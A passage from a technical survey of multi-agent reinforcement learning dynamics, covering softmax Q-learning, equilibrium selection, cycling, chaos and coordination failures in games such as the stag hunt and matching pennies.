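The first agent underestimates the value of both actions. It cooperates nine times out of ten, so its estimate for cooperating rises quickly, while its estimate for defecting is updated less often and rises more slowly. For a while it becomes more cooperative, although defecting earns twice as much. The selection-mutation equation cannot describe this because it assigns a single direction of change to each pair of policies, and the two agents have the same policy.

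Kaisers and Tuyls removed the mismatch in 2010 by changing the algorithm. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, or FAQ-learning, divides the step size by the probability of the chosen action:

Qᵢ → Qᵢ + (α/xᵢ) (r − Qᵢ)

When the agent plays an action that it chooses with probability xᵢ, the action's Q-value now moves by α/xᵢ times the error. This averages α(uᵢ − Qᵢ) per round, as the derivation requires. In his thesis, *Learning against Learning*, Kaisers says he adapted the algorithm to the model because the idealised model behaved better than the real algorithm. Coucheney and colleagues point out that Leslie and Collins had already divided the step size by xᵢ in their work on Q-learning in games.

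The correction makes the estimates for rare actions noisier. If α is 0.01 and the agent plays an action 5 per cent of the time, the step for that action is 0.2, so one lucky reward shifts the estimate a long way. Once the probability falls below α, the step exceeds 1 and the estimate overshoots the reward the agent has just received. An implementation therefore has to cap the step, so it departs from the equation for very rare actions.

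Both rules come to rest at the same policies, because in each case the average change is zero only when every Q-value equals the average reward of its action. They differ in path and speed, and in a game with several stable outcomes, the one the agents reach can depend on the path. The ordinary rule is still used, for example in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026), which combines softmax choice with updates to the chosen action only.

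### Near a Nash equilibrium, seldom on it

At a fixed point inside the square, the two terms of the equation cancel, which happens when

xᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ/τ)

for every action of every agent. Economists call such a set of policies a quantal response equilibrium: each agent favours better actions without always choosing the best one.

These points rarely coincide with Nash equilibria. At a Nash equilibrium where an agent always plays one action, the logarithm in the two-action equation is infinite, and no finite reward can balance it. At a mixed Nash equilibrium, the two actions earn the same, so g is zero and only the mutation term remains, which moves the agent toward playing both actions equally often. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide only where every agent chooses uniformly, as in matching pennies.

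In the prisoner's dilemma, FAQ-learners settle into cooperating 23 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 10 per cent at τ = 0.5 and less than 1 per cent at τ = 0.2. Their mistaken cooperation happens to benefit both players, who each earn about 1.63 at τ = 1, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

Measured in rewards, the learners' final distance from equilibrium has a simple limit. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) shows that, against fixed rewards, the learner in effect maximises its average reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy. The entropy of a choice between n actions is at most ln n, so at a fixed point no agent could gain more than τ ln n (about 0.69τ with two actions) by switching to its best action. Garrido-Merchán connects the same equilibrium concept to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a family of single-agent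 methods that reward an agent for keeping its policy random.

A small loss in reward does not guarantee that the policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan found games with one Nash equilibrium in which agents with different temperatures can settle far from it. For example, suppose the row agent's first action earns 0.1 + y more than its second, and the column agent's first action earns x − 0.8 more than its second, where x and y are the probabilities that the row and column agents play their first actions. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play their first action. If the row agent has a temperature of 0.2 and the column agent 0.01, there are two stable outcomes. One is very close to the equilibrium. In the other, the row agent plays its first action only 62 per cent of the time, so the column agent almost always plays its second. The row agent loses just 0.04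 per round by exploring, so it has little reason to stop. This second outcome disappears when both temperatures are low enough.

### Why two agents with two actions always settle

Two independent proofs show that FAQ-learning converges in games with two agents and two actions. Both use the selection-mutation equation, so they describe the limit of small steps. Kaisers and Tuyls examined the stability of the fixed points, which covers paths that start close to them, while Kianercy and Galstyan covered every starting point inside the square.

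They replace each probability by its log-odds, p = ln(x/(1 − x)) and q = ln(y/(1 − y)). If both agents have the same temperature, the equations become

dp/dt = α (g/τ − p) and dq/dt = α (h/τ − q)

where h is the column agent's payoff gradient. Since g depends only on the partner's policy, p enters its own equation only through the term −αp, and q likewise. Any patch of starting points in the plane of p and q therefore shrinks in area at the constant rate 2α as its points move. A cycle would be a closed loop, and the region inside it would have to keep its area forever, so no cycle can exist. The paths also cannot run off to the edges, because the rewards are bounded and the terms −αp and −αq pull them back. In a plane, that leaves convergence to a fixed point as the only possibility.

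This settles a disagreement with *An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games*, which had reported cycles. Kianercy and Galstyan believe these were slow convergence, which is easy to mistake for cycling because the cycles of matching pennies die out slowly at low temperatures.

The argument works only in two dimensions. With more actions or more agents, volumes still shrink, but the extra dimensions allow a path to keep moving without ever repeating or converging. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues note in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* that earlier work found convergence less likely as the number of agents grows.

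### One outcome becomes two

Temperature has the strongest effect in a game with several Nash equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

| Battle of the sexes | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Let x and y be the probabilities of choosing opera. Opera beats football for the row agent when y is above 1/3, and for the column agent when x is above 2/3. The Nash equilibria are both at the opera, both at the football, and a mixed one at (⅔, ⅓), where each agent leans towards its own favourite. With a common temperature the learning equations are

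dx/dt = αx(1 − x) [(3y − 1)/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))]

dy/dt = αy(1 − y) [(3x − 2)/τ − ln(y/(1 − y))]

At high temperatures the agents have one fixed point, at which each leans slightly towards its favourite event and they often choose different events. The point's stability depends on how strongly the agents react to each other. If the column agent's log-odds rise by a small amount δ, its probability of opera rises by y(1 − y)δ. The row agent's log-odds then move towards a level that is 3y(1 − y)δ/τ higher. The column agent reacts to the row agent in the same way, with x in place of y. At the fixed point y equals 1 − x, so each reaction multiplies the change by the same factor, 3x(1 − x)/τ. If this factor is below 1, the reactions shrink and the disturbance dies out. If it is above 1, they grow and both agents move towards the same event.

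The threshold is therefore τ = 3x(1 − x). Solving this together with the fixed-point condition, 2 − 3x = τ ln(x/(1 − x)), gives x ≈ 0.584 and τ ≈ 0.729. Below this temperature, the old fixed point remains but repels, and two attracting ones appear on either side of it. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points is a bifurcation.

| τ | Fixed point between the two events | Attracting outcomes |
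|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.545, 0.455) | the same point |
| 1 | (0.571, 0.429) | the same point |
| 0.7 | (0.586, 0.414), unstable | (0.743, 0.581) and (0.419, 0.257) |
| 0.5 | (0.599, 0.401), unstable | (0.957, 0.851) and (0.149, 0.043) |
| 0.2 | (0.631, 0.369), unstable | (1.000, 0.993) and (0.007, 0.000) |

Below the threshold, a pair that starts with x + y above 1 ends up mostly at the opera, and a pair that starts with x + y below 1 mostly at the football. Agents that start at (½, ½) are on the boundary, so chance decides which outcome they reach. Both agents gain from the split into two outcomes, even the one that likes the outcome less. At τ = 1 each earns 0.73 on average, while at τ = 0.5, in the opera outcome, the row agent earns 1.64 and the column agent 0.83.

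The two outcomes grow apart gradually as the temperature falls, because the game favours neither event. Kianercy and Galstyan show that in most coordination games the change is abrupt, and that the outcome that survives at high temperatures is the one whose action earns a higher reward against a partner who chooses at random. In the stag hunt with rewards of 4, 3 and 1, that action is hunting hare. Their condition puts the threshold at about τ = 0.32. Just below it, a pair can still settle at hunting stag 88 per cent of the time, but just above it, every pair ends up hunting stag about 0.2 per cent of the time.

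This matters because a common practice is to start with a high temperature and lower it during learning. According to Bloembergen and colleagues, FAQ-learners converge near Nash equilibria when the temperature decreases this way. But if the temperature falls slowly from a high value, agents in the stag hunt first converge to the only fixed point, which is on the hare side, and then follow it to the hare equilibrium.

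### Choosing a temperature from the equation

The same calculations can help a designer choose parameters before running the learners. *An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games* argued for this use and showed that the selection-mutation equation predicts the paths of Q-learners. An earlier conference paper, *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics* (’t Hoen and Tuyls, 2004), works through an example.

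Two agents each choose one of two tasks. If they choose different tasks, each earns 1. If they choose the same one, a coin toss decides which of them earns 1, and the other gets nothing. For each possible result of the coin tosses, ’t Hoen and Tuyls drew arrows showing the direction of learning at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1 (which they write as the inverses, 2 and 10). At 0.5, even when the coin tosses favoured one division of the tasks, the agents were expected to settle at a split of about 83 to 17 per cent, so they would still sometimes choose the same task. At 0.1, the arrows led to a clean division of labour. They then ran Q-learners at 0.1 from 25 starting policies, and the runs followed the arrows.

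The threshold condition explains the difference. A clash is worth 0.5 to each agent on average over the coin tosses, so the first task's advantage is 0.5 − y. Each agent's reaction to the other now has strength x(1 − x)/τ, which is 1/(4τ) at (½, ½). The pair can therefore divide the tasks reliably only when τ is below 0.25.

Changing the rewards also moves the threshold. ’t Hoen and Tuyls tested COIN (collective intelligence), a method that rewards each agent for its contribution to the group's result. In their version, an agent gets 1 for choosing a task nobody else has chosen and −1 otherwise. The first task's advantage becomes 2 − 4y, four times as steep, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 1, so agents can explore far more and still divide the work. In larger groups, with as many tasks as agents, systems of 100 or more agents reached about 0.8 of full performance with ordinary rewards,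 while COIN solved the problem efficiently. The equation was plotted only for two agents, so it offers an explanation of the larger groups' results more than a prediction.

### Softmax and ε-greedy

Many Q-learners use a different exploration rule, ε-greedy. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an action at random. With two actions, it plays the first with probability either 1 − ε/2 or ε/2. The size of the gap between the Q-values has no effect, and the policy jumps when their order changes. The step in the derivation that turned changing Q-values into a smoothly changing policy therefore fails.

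*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) uses the matching notion of equilibrium, a set of ε-greedy policies from which no agent gains by switching to another ε-greedy policy. Its algorithm converges to such an equilibrium in games where some sequence of best replies leads to one from any starting policies. In the battle of the sexes, there are equilibria where both agents favour opera and where both favour football when ε is below 2/3. Above 2/3, the agents explore too much to coordinate, and the only equilibrium has each favouring its own event. In the equilibrium where both favour opera, each agent chooses it two thirds of the time just below the threshold, and the column agent's probability of choosing it drops suddenly to one third just above. Softmax learners in the same game pass through every policy in between.

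Jumps can also keep learning from settling. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that softmax learners always converge in the prisoner's dilemma. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of the same game in which ε-greedy learners, from some starting points, kept switching between regimes.

*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) compares the behavior of several learning algorithms in four two-action games with the predictions of the replicator equation. Q-learners with a table of values and softmax choice moved in the directions the equation predicts when their learning rates were small enough. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, matched the equation less well. With softmax choice, most but not all of their runs in the prisoner's dilemma ended near the predicted point, and their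 cycles in matching pennies widened. With ε-greedy choice, the networks in the prisoner's dilemma settled at one of two points, although the replicator equation has only one stable outcome there.

Two features of the comparison limit what it can show about exploration. Rudd-Jones and colleagues plotted the plain replicator equation, without the mutation term, so a run that stops short of a corner may agree with the selection-mutation equation and still look like a deviation. They recorded action probabilities for the softmax networks, but for the ε-greedy networks they recorded parameters that do not correspond to probabilities. The second fixed point is therefore evidence that the learning process has two resting states, but it does not by itself show how often the ε-greedy agents cooperated.

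## When do the learners settle, and when do they cycle?

Two softmax Q-learners with two actions each always settle, but two Cross learners playing matching pennies circle the equilibrium. The replicator equations for this game, in which the row agent wins if the coins match, are short enough to show where the difference comes from:

dx/dt = x (1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y (1 − y)(1 − 2x)

### A quantity that never changes

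Paths in this game close because the product P = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) keeps its starting value. To see why it does, take its logarithm, which changes at the rate

(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt + (1 − 2y)/(y(1 − y)) · dy/dt

Putting in the two equations gives (1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x), which is zero everywhere in the square. The two agents' effects on ln P cancel, so P stays constant as they learn. P is 1/16 at the equilibrium and 0 on the edges, and each value in between corresponds to one closed loop. The loop through (0.8, 0.5) takes about 14 units of time, or about 14,000 rounds for Cross learners with a step size of 0.001. The loop through (0.99, 0.5) takes about 24 units, because agents change slowly when they play one action almost all the time.

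The average over a lap is still the equilibrium. The row agent's log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at the rate 2y − 1. They return to their starting value after a full lap, so 2y − 1 averages zero and y averages one half. The same argument for the column agent shows that x averages one half. Each agent's reward also averages one half, which is what it would earn at the equilibrium.

That average can mislead, because at no moment of the lap are both agents playing the equilibrium policy. When play passes through (0.8, 0.5), a partner that noticed could earn 0.8 by always playing tails. Many guarantees in this field concern only the average. For example, an agent has no regret if, over a long run, its average reward is at least what its best single action would have earned against the same partner. Cycling agents meet this standard because, over each lap, heads and tails would each have earned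 an average of one half, the same as the agent earned.

### Exploration turns the circle into a spiral

Adding the exploration term of the selection-mutation equation gives

dx/dt = αx (1 − x) [(2y − 1)/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))]

dy/dt = αy (1 − y) [(1 − 2x)/τ − ln(y/(1 − y))]

The reward terms cancel in the rate of change of ln P as before. What remains is

α (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)) + α (2y − 1) ln(y/(1 − y))

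Both parts are positive unless the agent plays heads exactly half the time, because 2x − 1 and the log-odds always have the same sign. P therefore rises until it reaches 1/16, and play spirals in to (½, ½). Bloembergen and colleagues note that the spiral is hard to see in a plot of the arrows and becomes clear only when you follow a single path.

Near the equilibrium, the learners' distance from it shrinks at the rate α whatever the temperature τ, while one lap around it takes 4πτ/α rounds. After each lap, 28 per cent of the distance remains at τ = 0.1 and 88 per cent at τ = 0.01. In a short experiment at the lower temperature, one could easily mistake the path for a closed loop.

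When a game's Nash equilibrium is not uniform, Q-learners spiral in to a different point. Suppose the row agent earns 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. At the Nash equilibrium, the row agent still plays heads half the time and the column agent plays heads a quarter of the time. Q-learners with τ = 0.5 settle where the row agent plays heads with probability about 0.67 and the column agent with probability about 0.34.

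### Finite steps push play outwards

The replicator equation describes infinitely small steps, but a real learner takes finite ones. Each step goes straight along the arrow at the current point while the loop curves away, so the step ends slightly outside the loop. Under gradient ascent, with a = x − ½ and b = y − ½, one step moves the pair from (a, b) to (a + 2αb, b − 2αa). The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 4α² per step, from any starting point. The distance doubles in about 35 rounds at α = 0.1, 3,500 at 0.01 and 350,000 at 0.001.

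*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) studies the same effect in multiplicative weights, a rule whose limit for small steps is the replicator equation. Earlier proofs had shown that in zero-sum games the rule moves strictly farther from an equilibrium that uses every action. Cheung and Piliouras find that its behaviour is also unpredictable. They represent each agent's position by its accumulated payoffs and show that the region filled by a set of nearby starting points grows exponentially. Small differences in the starting point double within O(1/α²) rounds. The effect persists when the step size shrinks slowly and when agents use different step sizes.

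The drift carries play to the edge of the square. In zero-sum games with two actions each, gradient descent with a fixed step gains a constant amount of energy (a measure of distance from the equilibrium) per round, until at least one agent always plays a single action (*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, 2019). *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that agents that learn from sampled play also approach the boundary with probability 1. Two Cross learners that start exactly at the equilibrium of matching pennies leave it in the first round, because exactly one of them wins and moves by α/2.

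Exploration pulls the learners towards the equilibrium and finite steps push them away, so whether they settle depends on which effect is stronger. For softmax learners that update both Q-values towards their average rewards, the spiral near the equilibrium turns outwards once the step size α exceeds 8τ²/(1 + 4τ²). This limit is about 0.077 at temperature τ = 0.1, but only 0.0008 at τ = 0.01. A designer who lowers the temperature to get closer to a Nash equilibrium may therefore have to lower the step size much faster. The networks whose cycles widened in Rudd-Jones and colleagues' matching pennies runs may have exceeded a similar limit, although their learning rule was more complicated.

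### Rules that slow down at the right moment

With very small steps, gradient ascent moves in circles, because the squared distance from the centre, a² + b², does not change. Pairs that start in a corner of the square run into an edge, slide along it, and end on the largest circle that fits inside. The two variants of gradient ascent converge because they change each agent's speed as it goes round.

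In matching pennies an equilibrium policy always earns one half, so when one agent is winning the other is losing, and under win-or-learn-fast the loser takes the larger steps. If the row and column agents have step sizes α_r and α_c, the squared distance to the equilibrium changes at the rate 4ab(α_r − α_c). The row agent has the smaller step when ab is positive, because it is then winning, and the larger step when ab is negative, because it is then losing, so the rate is negative in both cases. If the large step is twice the small one, each lap around the equilibrium cuts the distance to a quarter of what it was.

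Weighted policy learning slows an agent as it nears the end of its range, and it needs no equilibrium policy for comparison. Under this rule the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate −4α|ab|(|a| + |b|), which is never positive. The rate shrinks with the cube of the distance, so the spiral keeps slowing.

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, use the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics from evolutionary game theory, which converge for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues wanted their agents with stored rewards to follow these dynamics. With two actions, x changes at the rate (1 − x)²g when the gradient g is positive and x²g when it is negative, so the factor that slows learning in weighted policy learning is squared. The table shows five rules started from (0.8, 0.5), all with very small steps.

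| Learning rule | Distance from equilibrium at start | After one lap | After two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross learning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Win-or-learn-fast, step doubled when losing | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Weighted policy learning | 0.3 | 0.115 | 0.071 |
| BNN dynamics | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.041 |

Researchers call this last-iterate convergence, because the policies themselves settle and not just their average. The usual way to get it in larger zero-sum games is to add to the rewards a term that depends on the agent's own policy, as in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). Like exploration, the extra term moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium, so these methods pull each agent towards a reference policy and update that policy from time to time. This requires choosing how strong the pull is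 and when to update. Zhang and Stella avoid both choices by using the BNN dynamics, which rest at the Nash equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game without an added term. In a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs kept changing, their dynamics stayed close to the moving equilibrium, while the regularised replicator equation swung widely around it.

Noise limits how close play gets to equilibrium. Zhang and Stella measure the distance by the squares of the gains still available to the players. With suitably shrinking step sizes, this measure falls in proportion to t^(−2/3), where t is the number of rounds, until it reaches a floor proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. The floor comes from the same bias that Zhang and colleagues' agents reduce by storing rewards. The guarantee and the floor apply only to zero-sum games.

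### Recurrence and chaos with more actions

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the cycling in matching pennies is typical of zero-sum games. It studies a family of rules called follow the regularized leader. Each agent adds up what every action would have earned so far, then plays the policy that maximises this total minus a penalty for being too certain. A penalty based on entropy gives the replicator equation, and one based on squared probabilities gives a form of gradient ascent. Every rule in the family has no regret, because its average shortfall is at most a constant divided by the time played.

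Their proof first shows that an agent's totals grow at a rate that depends on its partner's policy but not on its own. A patch of starting points, plotted by the differences between totals, therefore keeps its volume as it moves. For softmax Q-learners the patch shrinks, because they forget old rewards. The proof then uses a conserved quantity, the general form of ln P, which exists if some equilibrium gives every action positive probability. This quantity stops the differences from growing without limit. Because the flow preserves volume and stays within bounds, Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that almost every path returns as close as one likes to its starting point, infinitely often. The result also holds when agents use different penalties, and it extends to networks of agents that play zero-sum games with their neighbours.

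If every equilibrium leaves some action out, play first moves towards the smallest set of actions that contains all the equilibria, then keeps cycling among those actions. It settles only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each agent always plays one action. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends the recurrence result to harmonic games, where agents have conflicting interests but the game need not be zero-sum. In the simplest harmonic games, the gains and losses from every switch a single agent could make from a given cell of the payoff table add up to zero.

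Learners that return near their starting point need not do so at regular intervals. When two agents have two actions each, a conserved quantity confines their path to a closed curve. With three actions each, they have four free probabilities, so a path that conserves one quantity can still move in three dimensions. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated the replicator equation for rock-paper-scissors with different payoffs for ties. When ties were worth nothing, the motion was regular. When a tie moved 0.25 or 0.5 from one agent to the other, some starting points led to regular motion and others, finely interwoven with them, led to chaos. In the most chaotic run at 0.25, a small difference between two paths doubled about every 14 units of time. Of the five starting points for which they calculated this growth, three were chaotic at 0.25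 and four at 0.5.

Even the chaotic paths earn the Nash payoff on average, but payoffs vary more from round to round, so a risk-averse agent would prefer the equilibrium. If the two tie payoffs do not add up to zero, play approaches a cycle through pure rock, paper and scissors, and stays longer near each one on every pass. The stays lengthen steadily when the sum is negative and irregularly when it is positive. Sato and colleagues suspect that learners able to extrapolate would end in either equilibrium or chaos, because an opponent can exploit any regular pattern. This conjecture cannot be tested with Cross learners, because they do not model their partners.

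Exploration makes play settle in zero-sum games, including matching pennies, but not always in three-action games that are not zero-sum. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, prove that in zero-sum games, large populations of agents using a softmax rule on their regrets settle at a single quantal response equilibrium, however different the agents are at the start. Outside zero-sum games, agents that forget old rewards can still produce lasting cycles and chaos, according to *Coupled Replicator Equations*. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, modelled learners whose mistakes either led to cycles and chaos or suppressed chaos and brought play to the Nash equilibrium, depending on the pattern of mistakes.

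### Games that cannot cycle

In some games learning never cycles, because a single function Φ, called a potential, rises whenever one agent profits by switching actions. Φ assigns a number to every cell of the payoff table. Matching pennies has no potential. Starting with both agents playing heads, the column agent profits by switching to tails, then the row agent profits by switching to tails, then the column agent by returning to heads, and then the row agent by returning to heads. Φ would have to rise at each of these four steps and still end at its starting value, which is impossible.

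Suppose that Φ rises by exactly the amount the switching agent gains, and let g and h be the two agents' payoff gradients. The average of Φ under the current policies then changes at the rate

g · dx/dt + h · dy/dt = x (1 − x) g² + y (1 − y) h²

This is positive until both agents stop moving. Cycles are impossible because Φ rises along the whole path and so can't return to its starting value.

The stag hunt has such a potential, equal to 1 when both agents hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 when they choose differently. Φ is larger at hare, where each agent earns 3, than at stag, where each earns 4, because it measures what an agent gains by switching alone, not how well the pair does. A potential therefore guarantees that learning settles, but not that it settles on the outcome with the higher payoffs.

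*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* describes a way to give any game a potential by changing its rewards. The algorithm draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever a single agent can make that switch without lowering its own reward, and labels the arrow with the agent's gain. Cells that can reach one another along the arrows form a group, and all cells in a group get the same value. Groups with no incoming arrows get 0. For every other group, the algorithm adds the gain on each incoming arrow to the value of the group it comes from, and assigns the largest of these sums. Each agent then learns from this common value instead of its own reward.

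The test used the replicator equation to simulate 1,000 random games with two agents and ten actions per agent, and 1,000 with three agents and four actions per agent. The rewards below are averages in the original game.

| | Two agents, ten actions | Three agents, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that converged, changed rewards | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| Runs that converged, original rewards | 8.6% | 11.8% |
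| Final reward, changed rewards | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Final reward, original rewards | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The gap in convergence is partly due to each original game getting no more time than its changed version needed. The reward figures are averages, and results can be worse in individual games. In matching pennies, and in the version where matching heads pays 3, all four cells form one group, so every reward becomes zero and the agents "converge" by staying wherever they start. In the version that pays 3, their combined earnings can be as low as 1, compared with 1.25 at the Nash equilibrium. The method also needs the whole payoff table, whose size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

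### Predicting the outcome from a graph of preferences

The same arrows, without the gains on them, form a game's preference graph. Theorists have long hoped to predict the outcomes of learning from this graph alone. A sink equilibrium is a set of cells that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. In the prisoner's dilemma it is mutual defection, and in matching pennies it is all four cells. An attractor of the replicator equation is a smallest region that draws in all nearby paths. Earlier work had shown that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, and theorists conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria match one to one.

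Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved it. One of their examples rests on three agents who choose between A and B and all earn 1 if an odd number of them choose B, and 0 otherwise. From AAA, one switch to B gives everyone 1, and nobody wants to move again, so no chain of single switches leads to BBB. Learning agents, however, change their probabilities at the same time. If all three play B with the same probability w, the replicator equation gives

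dw/dt = w (1 − w)(2w − 1)²

which is positive everywhere except at 0, ½ and 1. Paths therefore lead from AAA to the midpoint and from the midpoint to BBB. Biggar and Papadimitriou placed this game inside a larger one in which AAA and BBB belong to different sink equilibria. Any attractor that contains AAA must then contain BBB too. They also found a two-agent game with two sink equilibria and only one attractor. On the positive side, they give a condition under which a sink equilibrium in a two-agent game does define an attractor. It requires checking only the two-by-two blocks of the table, and all zero-sum and potential games meet it.

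*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) shows that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle in the graph is always an attractor, whatever the sizes of the gains. This covers a three-by-three game that Shapley published in 1964 as the first example of learners failing to reach equilibrium. For cycles in general, the paper gives an efficient stability test that uses the payoffs.

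Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, study the whole family of regularised rules. They prove that no profitable switch by a single agent can lead out of the set of cells that an attractor contains. The converse holds if the cells form a smaller game in which each agent is restricted to some of its actions, but it does not hold in general. In a three-agent example, no profitable switch leaves a set of cells, yet learners that start arbitrarily close to it drift away. Abbadi and colleagues therefore add a condition on the sizes of the payoffs that guarantees stability.

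Even a correct list of attractors can be uninformative. In matching pennies, the only attractor is the whole square, which is consistent with a circular path or any other. In the stag hunt, the graph correctly identifies the two corners where the agents coordinate, but the boundary between their basins depends on the size of the gains, which the graph leaves out.

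## Why do learners often settle on the worse of two equilibria?

Only about 26 per cent of starting policies in the stag hunt lead two learners to the better equilibrium. Learners lose reward when an attempt to coordinate fails, which steers them away from that equilibrium. The same problem holds learners back even in games where they share every reward.

### The stag hunt boundary

Stag pays only against a partner who hunts stag with probability above 2/3, so the learning equations are

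dx/dt = x (1 − x)(3y − 2) and dy/dt = y (1 − y)(3x − 2)

Dividing one by the other removes time and leaves the shape of the paths. With the terms in x and y on separate sides, this becomes

(3y − 2) / (y(1 − y)) · dy = (3x − 2) / (x(1 − x)) · dx

The fraction on the right equals 1/(1 − x) − 2/x, and its integral is −ln(1 − x) − 2 ln x. The left side integrates in the same way, so the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) stays constant along every path.

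The boundary consists of the paths that end at the mixed equilibrium, where x and y are both 2/3 and the ratio is 1. On these paths x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y), or x² − y² = x³ − y³. Both sides contain the factor x − y. Setting that factor to zero gives the diagonal, along which two agents with identical policies move away from the mixed equilibrium. Dividing by it gives the boundary:

x + y = x² + xy + y²

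This is an arc of an ellipse. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) gives the same curve solved for one agent's probability:

y = ½ (1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²))

The area under the curve is 1/3 + 2π/(9√3), or about 0.736, which leaves 0.264 for the stag basin.

Game theorists would have expected most starting points in the square to lead to hare because it is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average against a partner who picks each action half the time. Against such a partner, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2.5.

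The reward for failed coordination therefore strongly affects which equilibrium learners reach. If a lone stag hunter earned 0 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 3/4 and the boundary would become x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y), again excluding the diagonal. The stag basin would shrink from 26 to about 16 per cent of the square, although the payoffs at both equilibria would stay the same.

This altered stag hunt has the same learning equations as a game in which each agent earns 1 if both pick the first action, 3 if both pick the second, and nothing otherwise. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) plots the basins of attraction of that game, and about 84 per cent of the square of starting strategies leads to the equilibrium where each agent earns 3. In the stag hunt, the same 84 per cent leads to the equilibrium with the lower payoff, because the equations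 depend only on what an agent gains by switching actions while the other does not.

### Relative overgeneralization

This pull towards the safer action is called relative overgeneralization, a term from R. Paul Wiegand's work on cooperative coevolutionary algorithms. These algorithms split a problem into parts, evolve a separate population of candidates for each part, and score each candidate by how well it works with partners from the other populations. Wiegand's dissertation, *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003), found that if the score is an average over all partners, the populations can gather on a broad, mediocre peak and miss a tall, narrow one. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* says the winners tended to be "jacks-of-all-trades".

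Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, apply the idea to agents that learn by reward. Relative overgeneralization occurs when learners prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because its actions do better against arbitrary partner behaviour. In their example, both agents receive the reward in the cell:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
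| b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a partner who picks at random, action a has an average payoff of 3.33, b has 3.67 and c has 4.33. Learners that choose actions by average payoff therefore drift towards (c, c), which gives 7, although (a, a) gives 10. This happens even though no cell contains a penalty. Action c has the highest average because it also gives a positive payoff when the partner plays b, while a gives one only when the partner plays a.

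Wei and Luke state that the problem needs at least three actions per agent, but they study games in which both agents always receive the same reward. The stag hunt has only two actions, and its agents can receive different rewards. Suppose a game with shared rewards has two actions, and let the reward be A at the better equilibrium, B at the worse one, and p and q in the two mismatched cells. Against a random partner, the row agent prefers the worse action only if B + q is greater than A + p, and the column agent only if B + p is greater than A + q. Adding the two conditions gives B > A, which is false, so the worse action cannot look better to both agents. In the stag hunt it can, because a mismatch gives the hare hunter 3 and the stag hunter 1.

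### Two related problems

Learners can also fail to coordinate when no equilibrium is worse than another. Suppose two agents each earn 10 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Either action is reasonable, but the agents may settle on different ones, which Wei and Luke call miscoordination. Under the replicator equation, the line x + y = 1 separates two basins of equal size. Both lead to a reward of 10, so the starting point affects which equilibrium the pair reaches but not how much it earns. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran independent Q-learners with softmax choice on this game. The agents coordinated quickly and reached each equilibrium in about half of the runs.

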